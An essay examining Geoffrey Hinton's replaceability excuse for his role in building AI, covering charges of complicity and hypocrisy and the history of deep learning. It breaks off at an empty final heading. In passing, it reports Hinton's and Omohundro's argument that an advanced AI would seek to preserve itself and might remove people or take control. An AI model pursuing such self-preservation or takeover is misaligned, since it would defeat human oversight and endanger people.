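# Hinton's "somebody else would have" reply to the charge of complicity in dangerous AI

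## What did Hinton say, and how has his answer changed?

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern artificial intelligence (AI). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023, at 75, he left Google and began to warn the public about AI. Some of his warnings are about people who misuse AI to run cyberattacks, fake videos or design viruses, but he puts the most emphasis on the danger from AI itself. In September 2026, Ma (2026) quoted him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is a step towards a larger goal. Hinton explained to the media executive Hejuan Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing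 AI Takeover*, that anyone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport, and an AI with any goal must first stay in existence. Once it is smarter than people, it may not need them.

Hinton has been asked about his part in building AI that he now calls dangerous. One of his answers is that somebody else would have done the work anyway. This is the replaceability excuse, the claim that an act did not matter morally because someone else would have done the same thing. People often confuse the question of whether somebody else would have done the work with the question of whether that would excuse him. The first is hard to answer because it is about a counterfactual, or what would have happened if something had been different. Before taking up either question, it helps to set out what Hinton has said, because he has given several answers and they have changed.

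Hinton's work is on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength. To train the network, researchers feed it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and have the computer adjust every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Deep learning, which uses many layers of units, is the method behind current chatbots, which learn largely by predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the system's knowledge into it. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, Hinton compared people's control over such a system to their control over a child, because they can't change its behaviour by editing a few lines, as a programmer can with ordinary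 software. He also recalled that for about fifty years most people in AI thought the approach was rubbish. They preferred programs that reason with symbols and explicit rules.

### The normal excuse

The famous wording comes from a New York Times interview in the week before Hinton went public with his warnings about AI, reported in Metz (2023), *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Hinton, who had built a record-breaking image-recognition network in 2012 with his students Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

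Hinton called his reply an excuse, which concedes that something may have gone wrong and asks for less blame, whereas a justification would claim that the work was right to do. He asked for even less than that, since he called the excuse "normal", the word for a plea that everybody makes, and said he consoled himself with it, as people do about things that still bother them. This reading relies heavily on one sentence from a long conversation, but nothing else he told Metz suggests otherwise, and he did not say that his replaceability settled anything.

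Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, quoted the same sentence on the same day, but under a headline that omitted "part of him" and described Hinton as simply regretting his life's work.

### "Too sweet"

Hinton used to give a different answer. Metz recalled that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would borrow a line from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the American atomic bomb project: if a thing is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Metz wrote that Hinton no longer says this.

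*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, records one such answer, which Hinton gave while talking with Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he did not expect a machine with general intelligence before 2070, and that he expected political systems to use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked him why, in that case, he was doing the research.

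Hinton replied that he could offer "the usual arguments", but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", and he smiled awkwardly. The magazine gave the rest of Oppenheimer's remark, in which he said that people argue about what to do with the thing only after the technical success.

Both answers explain why Hinton did the work but leave open whether he should have, so neither is a defence. The 2015 answer also raises a problem for the 2023 one. In 2015 he set aside "the usual arguments" as something other than the truth about why he did the research. He did not list them, so we can't know whether "somebody else would do it" was among them, though it probably was. Eight years later he was consoling himself with that argument, which he called a normal excuse.

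The same evening, the reporter asked him whether people could control an AI. He replied that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with the partial exception of a baby and its mother. He still uses that example. So by 2015 he already had both of his present concerns, misuse and loss of control, but the danger did not yet feel close to him.

### Two kinds of regret

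Reporters asked Hinton about regret in a phone call in October 2024, on the day the Nobel committee announced his prize. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) quotes him distinguishing regret for doing "something you knew you shouldn't have done" from regret for something you would do again in the same circumstances, although it may not turn out well. He said he had the second kind, and he worried that the result might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control."

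He has since called the first kind guilty regret. The second can be called hindsight regret. The distinction ties guilt to what a person knew at the time, so if Hinton did not know of the dangers then, he can regret his work on AI without being guilty.

Two months later, in Stockholm to collect the prize, he repeated that he had no guilty regret. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he told a press conference, according to the Canadian Press story that ran as CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he added, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." He had said more about this the day before, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Asked what he could have done differently, he said he had always thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was a long way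 off, something "we could worry about later". He added that Alan Turing, in the early 1950s, had spent about a sentence on machines becoming smarter than people and had implied, as Hinton told it, that we would then be finished.

This wish does not fit well into either of his two categories. It is not guilty regret, because he did not knowingly do wrong. But it is more than sorrow at how things turned out, because it concerns his own failure to think about where the work was going. Most people would still fault a driver who didn't know his brakes were worn because he never checked them. The Turing example makes it harder for Hinton to say that nobody could have known, and he doesn't quite say that. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025, he granted that other people had recognised the risk twenty years earlier and that he had been slow (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025).

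In that interview the host, Steven Bartlett, asked Hinton how he felt about his life's work. Hinton said it made him sad, but he did not feel "particularly guilty" about developing AI forty years ago. He said nobody then had any idea it would come this fast. When a program can barely do anything, you want it to do a little more, and you don't worry about the stupid little thing taking over. He added, "It's not like I knowingly did something thinking this might wipe us all out", and said he now felt a duty to talk about the risks. Bartlett then asked how he would feel if he could look ahead and see that AI had led to human extinction. Hinton replied that he would use that knowledge to get people to press their governments for action, which is sensible but doesn't answer how he would feel.

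In these answers from 2024 and the first half of 2025, Hinton's only defense is ignorance. He never says that somebody else would have done the work.

### A week or two

Hinton gave the replaceability excuse again in December 2025, this time with an estimate of how much difference he had made. Zhao asked whether he had regrets about pushing the world into such a dangerous situation. Hinton again said he had no guilty regret. He said he had thought AI would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks", and that with the same knowledge he would do the same thing. He did regret "a bit" that AI was coming faster than expected. He added that a large number of people had developed AI together, and that the media's habit of crediting one person is nearly always nonsense in science. He allowed exceptions such as Newton and Einstein, without whom things "would have been delayed a lot", but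 did not count himself among them: "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two."

He therefore concluded that he did not feel "that guilty", because his choosing other work would not have made much difference. In 2023 he offered this thought as a comfort and called it an excuse. Here he gives it as a reason for not feeling guilty, or at least not very guilty, and no longer calls it an excuse.

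Hinton's figure of a week or two may reflect modesty more than a literal estimate. Whether it is right depends on the history of the field, but some of his own remarks count against it. He told Zhao in the same conversation that twenty or forty years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his. He had told Bartlett, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that he pushed neural networks for some fifty years because so few people believed in them. He also told Bartlett that AI would have had "a very different history" if Turing or the mathematician John von Neumann, both early believers in the approach, had not died young. By Hinton's own account, then, one person's absence can set this field back a long way.

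In January 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that he was "very sad" about what AI had become. Asked whether he would undo it, he said no, because it would have come without him and he might have "sped it up by a week or so". These quotations come from a summary of the broadcast, Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), so their wording is less certain than that of the December interview, but the two agree closely.

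Whether Hinton would undo his work is a harder question than the one he usually asks himself, which is whether he would do it again with the same knowledge. He can answer the usual question as he was in the 1980s, when he could not see what was coming. But he now thinks AI could wipe people out, so he can't cite ignorance as a reason for not undoing his work. To make his "no" bearable, he turned to replaceability instead. If the technology was coming anyway, undoing his work would change very little.

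A photographer who visited Hinton for the National Academies' *New Heroes* (May 2026) came away with "no sense that he regretted the work". That was a visitor's impression, though, and Hinton had by then said more than once that he regretted it in one sense.

By the autumn of 2026 he was talking mostly about what to do next. In September he briefed US senators. In an October podcast interview, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that companies should have to prove an advanced AI safe before releasing it, as drug makers do, and that there might be only a year or two left to prepare. The same month, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. But he does not think anyone can stop AI. He told One Decision in July 2025 that it has too many good uses, and according to Huxiu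 he said much the same in October 2026. This view resembles his excuse, because someone who believes that no government could halt AI now will easily believe that one professor could not have delayed it by choosing another career.

### Three replies

Hinton's answers contain three replies, and in December 2025 he combined all three in a few sentences. Each could be true while the others are false, so they need to be considered separately.

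"I was replaceable" is a claim about what would have happened without Hinton, so it doesn't depend on what he knew. If it is a good defense for him, it is just as good for a researcher who foresaw the whole danger and went ahead, which is a reason to be wary of it.

"I did not know" is a claim about Hinton's own mind, so it could clear him even if he had been as irreplaceable as Einstein. It is quite convincing for the 1980s, when neural networks could do next to nothing. It is much weaker for the years after 2015, because by then he had told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI for terror and had told a reporter that he doubted people could control it. For that period, he can plead at most that he thought the danger was decades away.

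"The work was collective" means that many people built AI, so no one of them should get all the credit or, presumably, all the blame. This differs from saying that Hinton was replaceable, though both claims make his role smaller. A lone inventor with a rival one week behind is replaceable, even though he shared the work with nobody. People who share work can also be irreplaceable, and Hinton has described such a case. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski worked out the theory of the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns from examples and one of the things the Nobel committee honoured. Hinton said in the Nobel Prize interview that they worked on it equally, and that neither would have had the theory without talking to the other.

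## What are the charges of complicity and hypocrisy, and do they hold?

Hinton's critics in May 2023 had different complaints. Some said he had built the technology he was warning about, or had grown rich from it, or had waited until he was leaving Google to speak. The angriest were women who had raised concerns inside Google years earlier and had lost their jobs there, and they asked why he had not spoken up then.

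### The charges

The simplest charge is that Hinton built the technology. Independent Australia compared him to Frankenstein and guessed that his part in making the monster would not trouble his sleep. The charge is persuasive largely because of what his admirers say about him. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), the host introduced him as a man without whom AI as we know it "may not exist". If that is even roughly right, he can't answer the charge by saying that he played a small part.

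He also made money. Google paid $44 million for the company he had started with his two students, and he then worked at Google for ten years (Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*). The job was part-time by the end (Smithsonian Magazine, *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*). He had also invested in Cohere, an AI company (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

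The columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner* that Hinton would have done more good by speaking out several years earlier, when researchers with no retirement to fall back on were raising the alarm. She cited his "too sweet" remark of 2015 as a sign that he had long been worried. Hinton had told CNN, in a story by Jennifer Korn, that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Mohammad Hosseini replied in West Hawaii Today (2023) that this "looks nothing like whistle-blowing", because a whistle-blower would tell the public what was happening behind Google's doors. Hosseini is right that the word doesn't fit, since Hinton disclosed nothing about Google and made a point of praising it.

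The charge that he did not back his colleagues follows several disputes at Google. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, began organising Google staff in 2017 against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. The staff protests prompted Google to drop a Pentagon AI contract and a search project in China, according to Daily Maverick (2019). Whittaker left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Google maintains that she resigned. Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Google fired Margaret Mitchell,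 another leader of the team, in 2021.

All three complain about Hinton's silence. Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that he had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power, and Gebru said he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Whittaker, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". Her argument is the best of the three. She said that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, so a colleague who stays quiet while the company retaliates is "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

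Hinton told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first, and that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI taking over. Whittaker replied to the first remark, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." Hinton gave a fuller reply in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He said that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking of the dangers, but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

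### What complicity requires

Being complicit means contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. The legal philosopher Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that wrongdoers and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through what the wrongdoer does. If you pay a hitman, he is the killer, and you are complicit because you caused him to kill.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin add a mental element. They require a contribution that is "neither involuntary nor accidental". The contributor must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that he is contributing to another person's action and that the action is wrong. A driver who never checked his brakes, for example, is at fault for not knowing that they were defective. An accomplice does not have to share the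 wrongdoer's aims.

Complicity also comes in degrees. A web summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how freely people acted and how much they knew. Contribution depends partly on how essential the act was and how close it came to the harm. Because responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula, someone with no responsibility has no blame, however terrible the harm. The second half concerns wanting the harm, and nobody accuses Hinton of wanting AI to hurt people, so only the first half matters for him. That half includes how bad the harm is, so if the harm is human extinction, even a little responsibility could leave him with a lot of blame.

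Critics seldom say whose wrong Hinton is supposed to have contributed to, and he could be complicit in one party's wrong without being complicit in another's. If a criminal uses AI to design a virus, the criminal is the wrongdoer. If an AI takes over, it may not be capable of wrongdoing, and then the wrongdoers would be whoever built it recklessly. Hinton thinks some people are already behaving recklessly. He told Zhao that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are irresponsible, and that most other company leaders know the risks but are in a very difficult position. If the treatment of Gebru was wrong, the wrongdoer was Google.

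### The 1980s and 2012

In the 1980s Hinton worked on backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Today's chatbots depend on it, so he did freely contribute to them. But his work was very far removed from any harm, because the companies he now calls reckless either did not exist then or had no interest in neural networks.

Besides Turing's warning, there was a 1965 paper in which the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Hinton could have read this, but he would have learned little from it about his own networks, which could do almost nothing and which most of the field expected to fail. He was hardly to blame for not knowing where they would lead, so the charge of complicity fails for this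 period.

Philosophers disagree about whether blameless ignorance excuses a wrong act or means that the act wasn't wrong. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes Iggy, who sweetens a friend's coffee without knowing that the sugar is poisoned. On the standard view, Iggy did something wrong but has a full excuse. Other philosophers think that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, and on their view Iggy did nothing wrong. When Hinton says that he would do the same again with the same knowledge, he seems to be claiming that he did nothing wrong either. He called replaceability an excuse, but he presents his ignorance as closer to a justification.

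By 2012 Hinton's contribution was larger and closer to commercial use, because his breakthrough image-recognition network that year attracted Google's interest. The warnings had also become more specific. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that an advanced AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Hinton makes very nearly the same argument about subgoals today.

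Hinton was perhaps a little at fault for not taking in the arguments that AI could become dangerous, but few leading researchers on neural networks took them seriously, and his system labelled photographs. He recalled in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Misuse was easier to foresee. The web summary of Lepora and Goodin gives the example of a researcher who improves face recognition. She contributes to whatever harm others later do with it, although she may not be to blame.

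The $44 million that Google paid Hinton and his students for their skill adds less to the charge than it seems to. Gardner allows that profiting from someone else's wrong is arguably a kind of complicity, as when a company benefits from roads that slaves built, but Google paid them before anyone had done the wrongs in question. The money matters more as a motive, because a well-paid scientist has a reason not to examine closely where the work is leading, though nothing shows that this happened to Hinton.

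### The Google years

The charge is much stronger for Hinton's later years at Google. His exchange with Bostrom shows that by 2015 he expected governments to misuse AI, and he went on working on it at a company with the means to build it. He knew roughly what governments would do, he knew it would be wrong, and he freely contributed, which meets Lepora and Goodin's minimum for complicity in that misuse. He could no longer say that he did not know, but he could still argue that the good in medicine and elsewhere outweighed the harm, and he might be right.

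In 2015 Hinton was ignorant about AI takeover but, unusually, he knew he was. Bruno discusses a relevant case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which. She ought to prescribe A. If she prescribed C and it turned out to be the cure, she would still have acted badly, because she knew she might be killing her patient.

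Hinton doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine more intelligent than they were, so he was in something like Jill's position. But Jill has to choose a drug now, whereas Hinton thought the dangerous choice was more than fifty years off and that others would have time to prepare. His defence depends on that forecast, which was common among researchers and badly wrong.

Gebru's paper gave Hinton another warning, but about different dangers. It was largely about language models absorbing prejudice from the text they learn from, while he was warning mainly about loss of control. A critic quoted in Thalen's *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* was therefore mostly wrong to say that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones over which her team had lost their jobs. Hinton can fairly say that the paper didn't warn him about takeover, but he can't claim to have had no notice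 of bias and discrimination after December 2020, when thousands of his colleagues were protesting about the treatment of a researcher who had written about them.

Whether Hinton was complicit depends partly on whether he helped Google do anything wrong. He says that Google behaved fairly responsibly. It had chatbots working before anyone else and did not release them, partly, he told Zhao, because it did not want to interfere with its search business. Olson accepts that Google held back its LaMDA chatbot for two years to make it safer and less biased, but she thinks a responsible company would also have tolerated criticism from its own staff. Hinton qualified his praise within days of leaving. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that Google was as responsible as one could expect under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders, which is "a very different thing" from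 serving everyone.

The remaining charge concerns Hinton's silence about his colleagues. Lepora and Goodin (2017), summarising their book *On complicity and compromise*, say that deliberately overlooking a wrong may fall short of complicity if it has no effect on the wrongdoer. It becomes complicity when the wrongdoer relies on the silence and does more wrong. Whittaker's argument therefore holds only if Hinton's silence made Google freer to push people out, and there is little evidence that it did. Google fired Mitchell after 2,600 employees had protested about Gebru, so one more name might not have stopped it. But Hinton's name would have had more influence than most. Olson reported that when he finally spoke, in 2023, Catherine Olsson of the AI company Anthropic wrote that she could already tell it would influence her.

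Gardner thinks that how much people must do to prevent the wrongs of others depends partly on how well placed they are to do it. Hinton was very well placed to be heard. If the colleagues he trusted could not agree about what had happened to Gebru, he was less well placed to judge it, so his explanation is reasonable in her case. It is a weaker answer to Whittaker's complaint, because nobody needs the details of a personnel dispute to have an opinion about AI for military drones.

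### Leaving Google

Hinton has given slightly different accounts of his departure. He told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, and when the news came out on May 1, he posted that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. In December 2025 he told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could "speak freely" to the New York Times. The later account makes his departure less of a sacrifice than the headlines suggested. It is also a reply to Hosseini's suggestion that he walked out when things started getting dirty.

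In PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), Hinton said that Google had not stopped him from speaking out while he worked there, but that people who work for a company "tend to self-censor". A commentator for the engineering body IET thought Hinton might consider it improper for a senior employee to take public positions that mix technology with politics and morals. That is a good reason for discretion about most company business, but a poor reason for keeping quiet about a threat to everybody.

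How much this matters depends on how long Hinton kept quiet. He says he changed his mind about the speed of AI only in his last year or so at Google, partly because, as Confino mentions, a chatbot could explain why his joke was funny. So he probably delayed warning about AI takeover for closer to a year than the decade his critics have in mind. Thalen complained that he had signed none of the open letters calling for a halt. By the end of that May, he had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Olson's charge holds better for misuse, which Hinton had been expecting since at least 2015.

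### Regret without fault

Hinton may have reason to regret his work in the 1980s even if he was blameless. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will regret the death too, but the driver's regret is different because he was the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver's friends would be right to tell him that he is not to blame, but they would think it odd if he agreed at once and drove on. He may well feel that he should do something for the family.

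Hinton's hindsight regret is close to Williams's idea, but it is mainly a worry about the outcome, which anybody could share. The duty to warn people that he described to Bartlett fits the idea better. Whittaker complained that Hinton enjoys "the glow of your penitence" after doing nothing when it mattered. But people can try to put right what they helped cause without having been guilty of anything, so his warnings need not be penance. They also don't make up for how he acted toward his former colleagues, where he may have been at fault. In the reply that Rolling Stone India printed, he explains himself but doesn't apologize.

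Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, contributed as much to deep learning but is open to fewer of these charges. O'Brien pointed out that he was the only one of the three who never took a job with a tech giant. He had warned for years about automated weapons and biased data, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Yet he told the BBC that May that he felt lost over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would move. Even without a Google career to regret, he was troubled by having helped to build the technology, and like Hinton he said he had misjudged its speed.

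### Hypocrisy and standing

Hypocrites condemn other people for what they do themselves, or profess principles they don't hold. Someone who worked on AI, came to think it dangerous and then said so has changed his mind, which isn't hypocrisy.

Hinton has not fully broken with his past, however. When he began his warnings, he had money in Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called such fears "detached from the reality" of what AI could do. In December 2025, asked what a young researcher should work on, Hinton recommended safety but added that it "would be exciting" to look for another idea as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots. His answer suggested that he still felt the attraction to discovery that he had earlier found irresistible.

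Owning shares in an AI company would be hypocritical if Hinton were telling everyone else to stop developing AI, but he told PBS News Hour that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". He asked for roughly equal effort on making AI more powerful and on keeping it under control. People may think that position reckless, but it is consistent with owning the shares.

Whether Hinton has standing to blame others is a separate question. Bruno notes that people who have done something similar may have no standing to blame a wrongdoer, but that the wrongdoer is no less blameworthy. Musk and Zuckerberg could tell Hinton that he is in no position to call them irresponsible. Their case would be weak if it relied on his work in the 1980s, when he didn't know the danger, and better if it relied on his years at Google after 2015. In either case, their own conduct would be no less irresponsible.

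The truth of his warning depends even less on his record, since his argument could be sound even if every charge against him were true. Whittaker conflated his record with the truth of his warning when she told Fast Company that the danger was "largely kind of made up". Her reasons were that nothing showed these systems were conscious and that people could still unplug the servers. Anyone can assess those reasons without knowing what Hinton did in 2020. Hinton's own argument about subgoals does not rely on consciousness, and on PBS News Hour he set the question of sentience aside.

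## Would somebody else have done it?

"Somebody else would have done it" can mean that somebody else would have made Hinton's discoveries, that they would have made them at about the same time, or that AI would have turned out much the same. Hinton's estimate that his absence would have delayed AI by a week or two depends on all three being true. The history of the field provides good support for the claim about the discoveries, but much weaker support for the claim about timing.

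The "somebody else" must also be someone whose work didn't depend on Hinton's. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he worked as a carpenter for about nine months before graduate school. If he had remained a carpenter, a researcher who took up neural networks because of his work might never have done so.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation starts from the error in a neural network's output and works backwards, calculating how much each connection contributed. It uses the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies effects along a path. Suppose a small increase in one connection's strength raises a unit's output by twice that amount, and any rise in the unit's output raises the error by three times as much. Then the error rises by six times the increase in strength, so the computer should weaken that connection. If a connection affects the error along several paths,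 the computer adds the effects together. One backward sweep calculates every connection's effect on the error, whereas testing a million connections separately would take a million trials.

Several people worked out backpropagation. According to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient version in his 1970 master's thesis, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos found it independently at Harvard in about 1971. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, his committee first doubted that it would work and later told him it was too trivial for a Harvard PhD. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, reinvented it in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, and in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper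 that made it famous.

Backpropagation is a clear case of multiple discovery, in which people or groups make the same finding independently. Hinton doesn't dispute this. When Schmidhuber objected in 2020 to a prize that credited Hinton with inventing it, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have done so, and that Rumelhart had invented it "long after people in other fields", as Synced reported in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020).

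Hinton was slow to see the value of backpropagation. When Rumelhart told him about it in 1982, Hinton said it wouldn't work because it would get stuck at mediocre solutions, and he preferred his own Boltzmann machines. His objections helped put Rumelhart off for a while. Terry Sejnowski tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times as fast as a Boltzmann machine, but Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines before he gave in. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. All ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

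Hinton does claim that he showed clearly that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations, and that this made it popular. As he described the experiment to Mitchell, he turned some family trees into 112 three-part statements, each giving a person, a relationship and a second person. He trained a small network on 104 of them to predict the last part from the other two, and kept eight for testing. The network learned to represent each person with six numbers, which stood for such things as nationality, generation and branch of the family, though nobody had supplied these categories. A referee later told Hinton that this example had persuaded the journal Nature to accept the paper. He now calls the network a tiny language model, because chatbots learn in much the same way.

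That demonstration is harder to replace than the algorithm. Hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s, and Werbos spent years failing to interest people in his version. The idea went largely unused from 1970 to 1986, so somebody had to make other researchers care about it. Rumelhart and Sejnowski might well have done that without Hinton, and so might LeCun. But Rumelhart wasn't fully independent of Hinton, whose work was part of what drew him to neural networks at a conference in 1979.

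### The years of neglect

Hinton's most original work, on Boltzmann machines, may have mattered least to today's chatbots, which don't use them. He told an interviewer at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that the machines were "a great idea that never worked that well".

A simplified version of the Boltzmann machine did help revive the field. By the early 2000s many researchers thought it was hopeless to train networks with many densely connected layers. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used the simplified machine to train such a network one layer at a time, then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) calls this a milestone on the way to deep learning, but adds that other methods later worked equally well. LeCun goes further in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history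 of deep learning*, saying that lots of data, very large networks and very fast computers made such tricks, including his own, "moot".

Still, someone had to keep working on neural networks until the data and the computers arrived, and few people wanted to. Machine-learning researchers had largely lost interest after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits, according to an account quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Deep Dojo quotes Yoshua Bengio recalling that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers, as sometimes happened.

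### AlexNet

In 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever entered their image-recognition network, now called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program makes five guesses about each photograph and scores an error if none is right. AlexNet's error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for conventional methods, according to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*.

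A Swiss group had already done something similar. In 2011 Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and two colleagues won a contest to recognise German traffic signs, also with a many-layered network running on graphics chips. *Man vs. Computer* (2012), by Johannes Stallkamp and colleagues, who ran the contest, reports that the winning network got 0.54% of the signs wrong, compared with an average of 1.16% for people, 1.69% for a network from LeCun's laboratory and 3.86% for the best program without a neural network. In relative terms this was a bigger win than AlexNet's, since the Swiss network made about a seventh as many errors as its best conventional rival. But the contest had only 43 kinds of sign, and its results were easier to ignore for people who worked on ordinary photographs.

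By 2011 at least two groups independent of Hinton had most of the technique. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun realised he could win the ImageNet contest with it and tried to get his students and postdocs to enter, but they all declined. In Toronto, Sutskever saw the same opportunity and pushed for it, while Hinton, by his own account, "didn't really want to work on it". Hinton bought Krizhevsky two graphics chips and contributed several ideas to the design. One was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout cut the error by about one percentage point.

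Neither the chips nor the photographs depended on Hinton. Nvidia had designed the chips for video games. Fei-Fei Li had started building the ImageNet collection as a young professor at Princeton. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes her as saying that "people did not believe in data" at the time. Hinton thinks he and his colleagues had the essentials in the 1980s and mainly lacked data and computing power. If he is right, a breakthrough was likely soon after both became available.

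Somebody else would likely have done it soon, but not necessarily within a fortnight. Li released ImageNet in 2009, and the winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests didn't use neural networks. The contest was annual, so if Toronto had missed it in 2012, the next chance to win would have been in 2013. Somebody could have published a striking result in between, but LeCun's laboratory had already passed up one opportunity.

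Hinton also recalled that Andrew Zisserman, one of his strongest opponents, changed his mind after AlexNet, and that within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than Toronto's. Skilled people could therefore catch up quickly once they believed in the method, but because AlexNet convinced Zisserman's group, their success doesn't show that they would have come to believe in it on their own.

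### The believers and their students

Hinton's recollections make him sound hard to replace. At Edinburgh in the 1970s, he said, everybody except the researcher David Willshaw told him neural networks were a waste of time. His supervisor kept urging him to give them up, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. He suspects he survived as a student only because his father and his supervisor both belonged to the Royal Society. He told Mitchell that, decades later, nobody at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley was working on neural networks. Even his department in Toronto refused to hire his former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov around 2012, because it thought it already had enough neural-network people.

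Because there were so few places to go, very good students came to Hinton. In 2009 two of them, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network could slightly outperform the best existing technology at a central part of speech recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Google all switched to neural networks for that task. Sutskever later helped develop a machine translation method at Google and then co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hinton may well have had more influence through his students than through any single paper.

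These students might have done much the same work elsewhere. LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber also ran laboratories, and in 2014 a group that included Bengio published a translation method very similar to Sutskever's. But those laboratories had few places, and Hinton's students would have taken places that other students could have had. Krizhevsky and Sutskever also probably would not have worked together if Hinton had not been in Toronto.

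### What studies of science show

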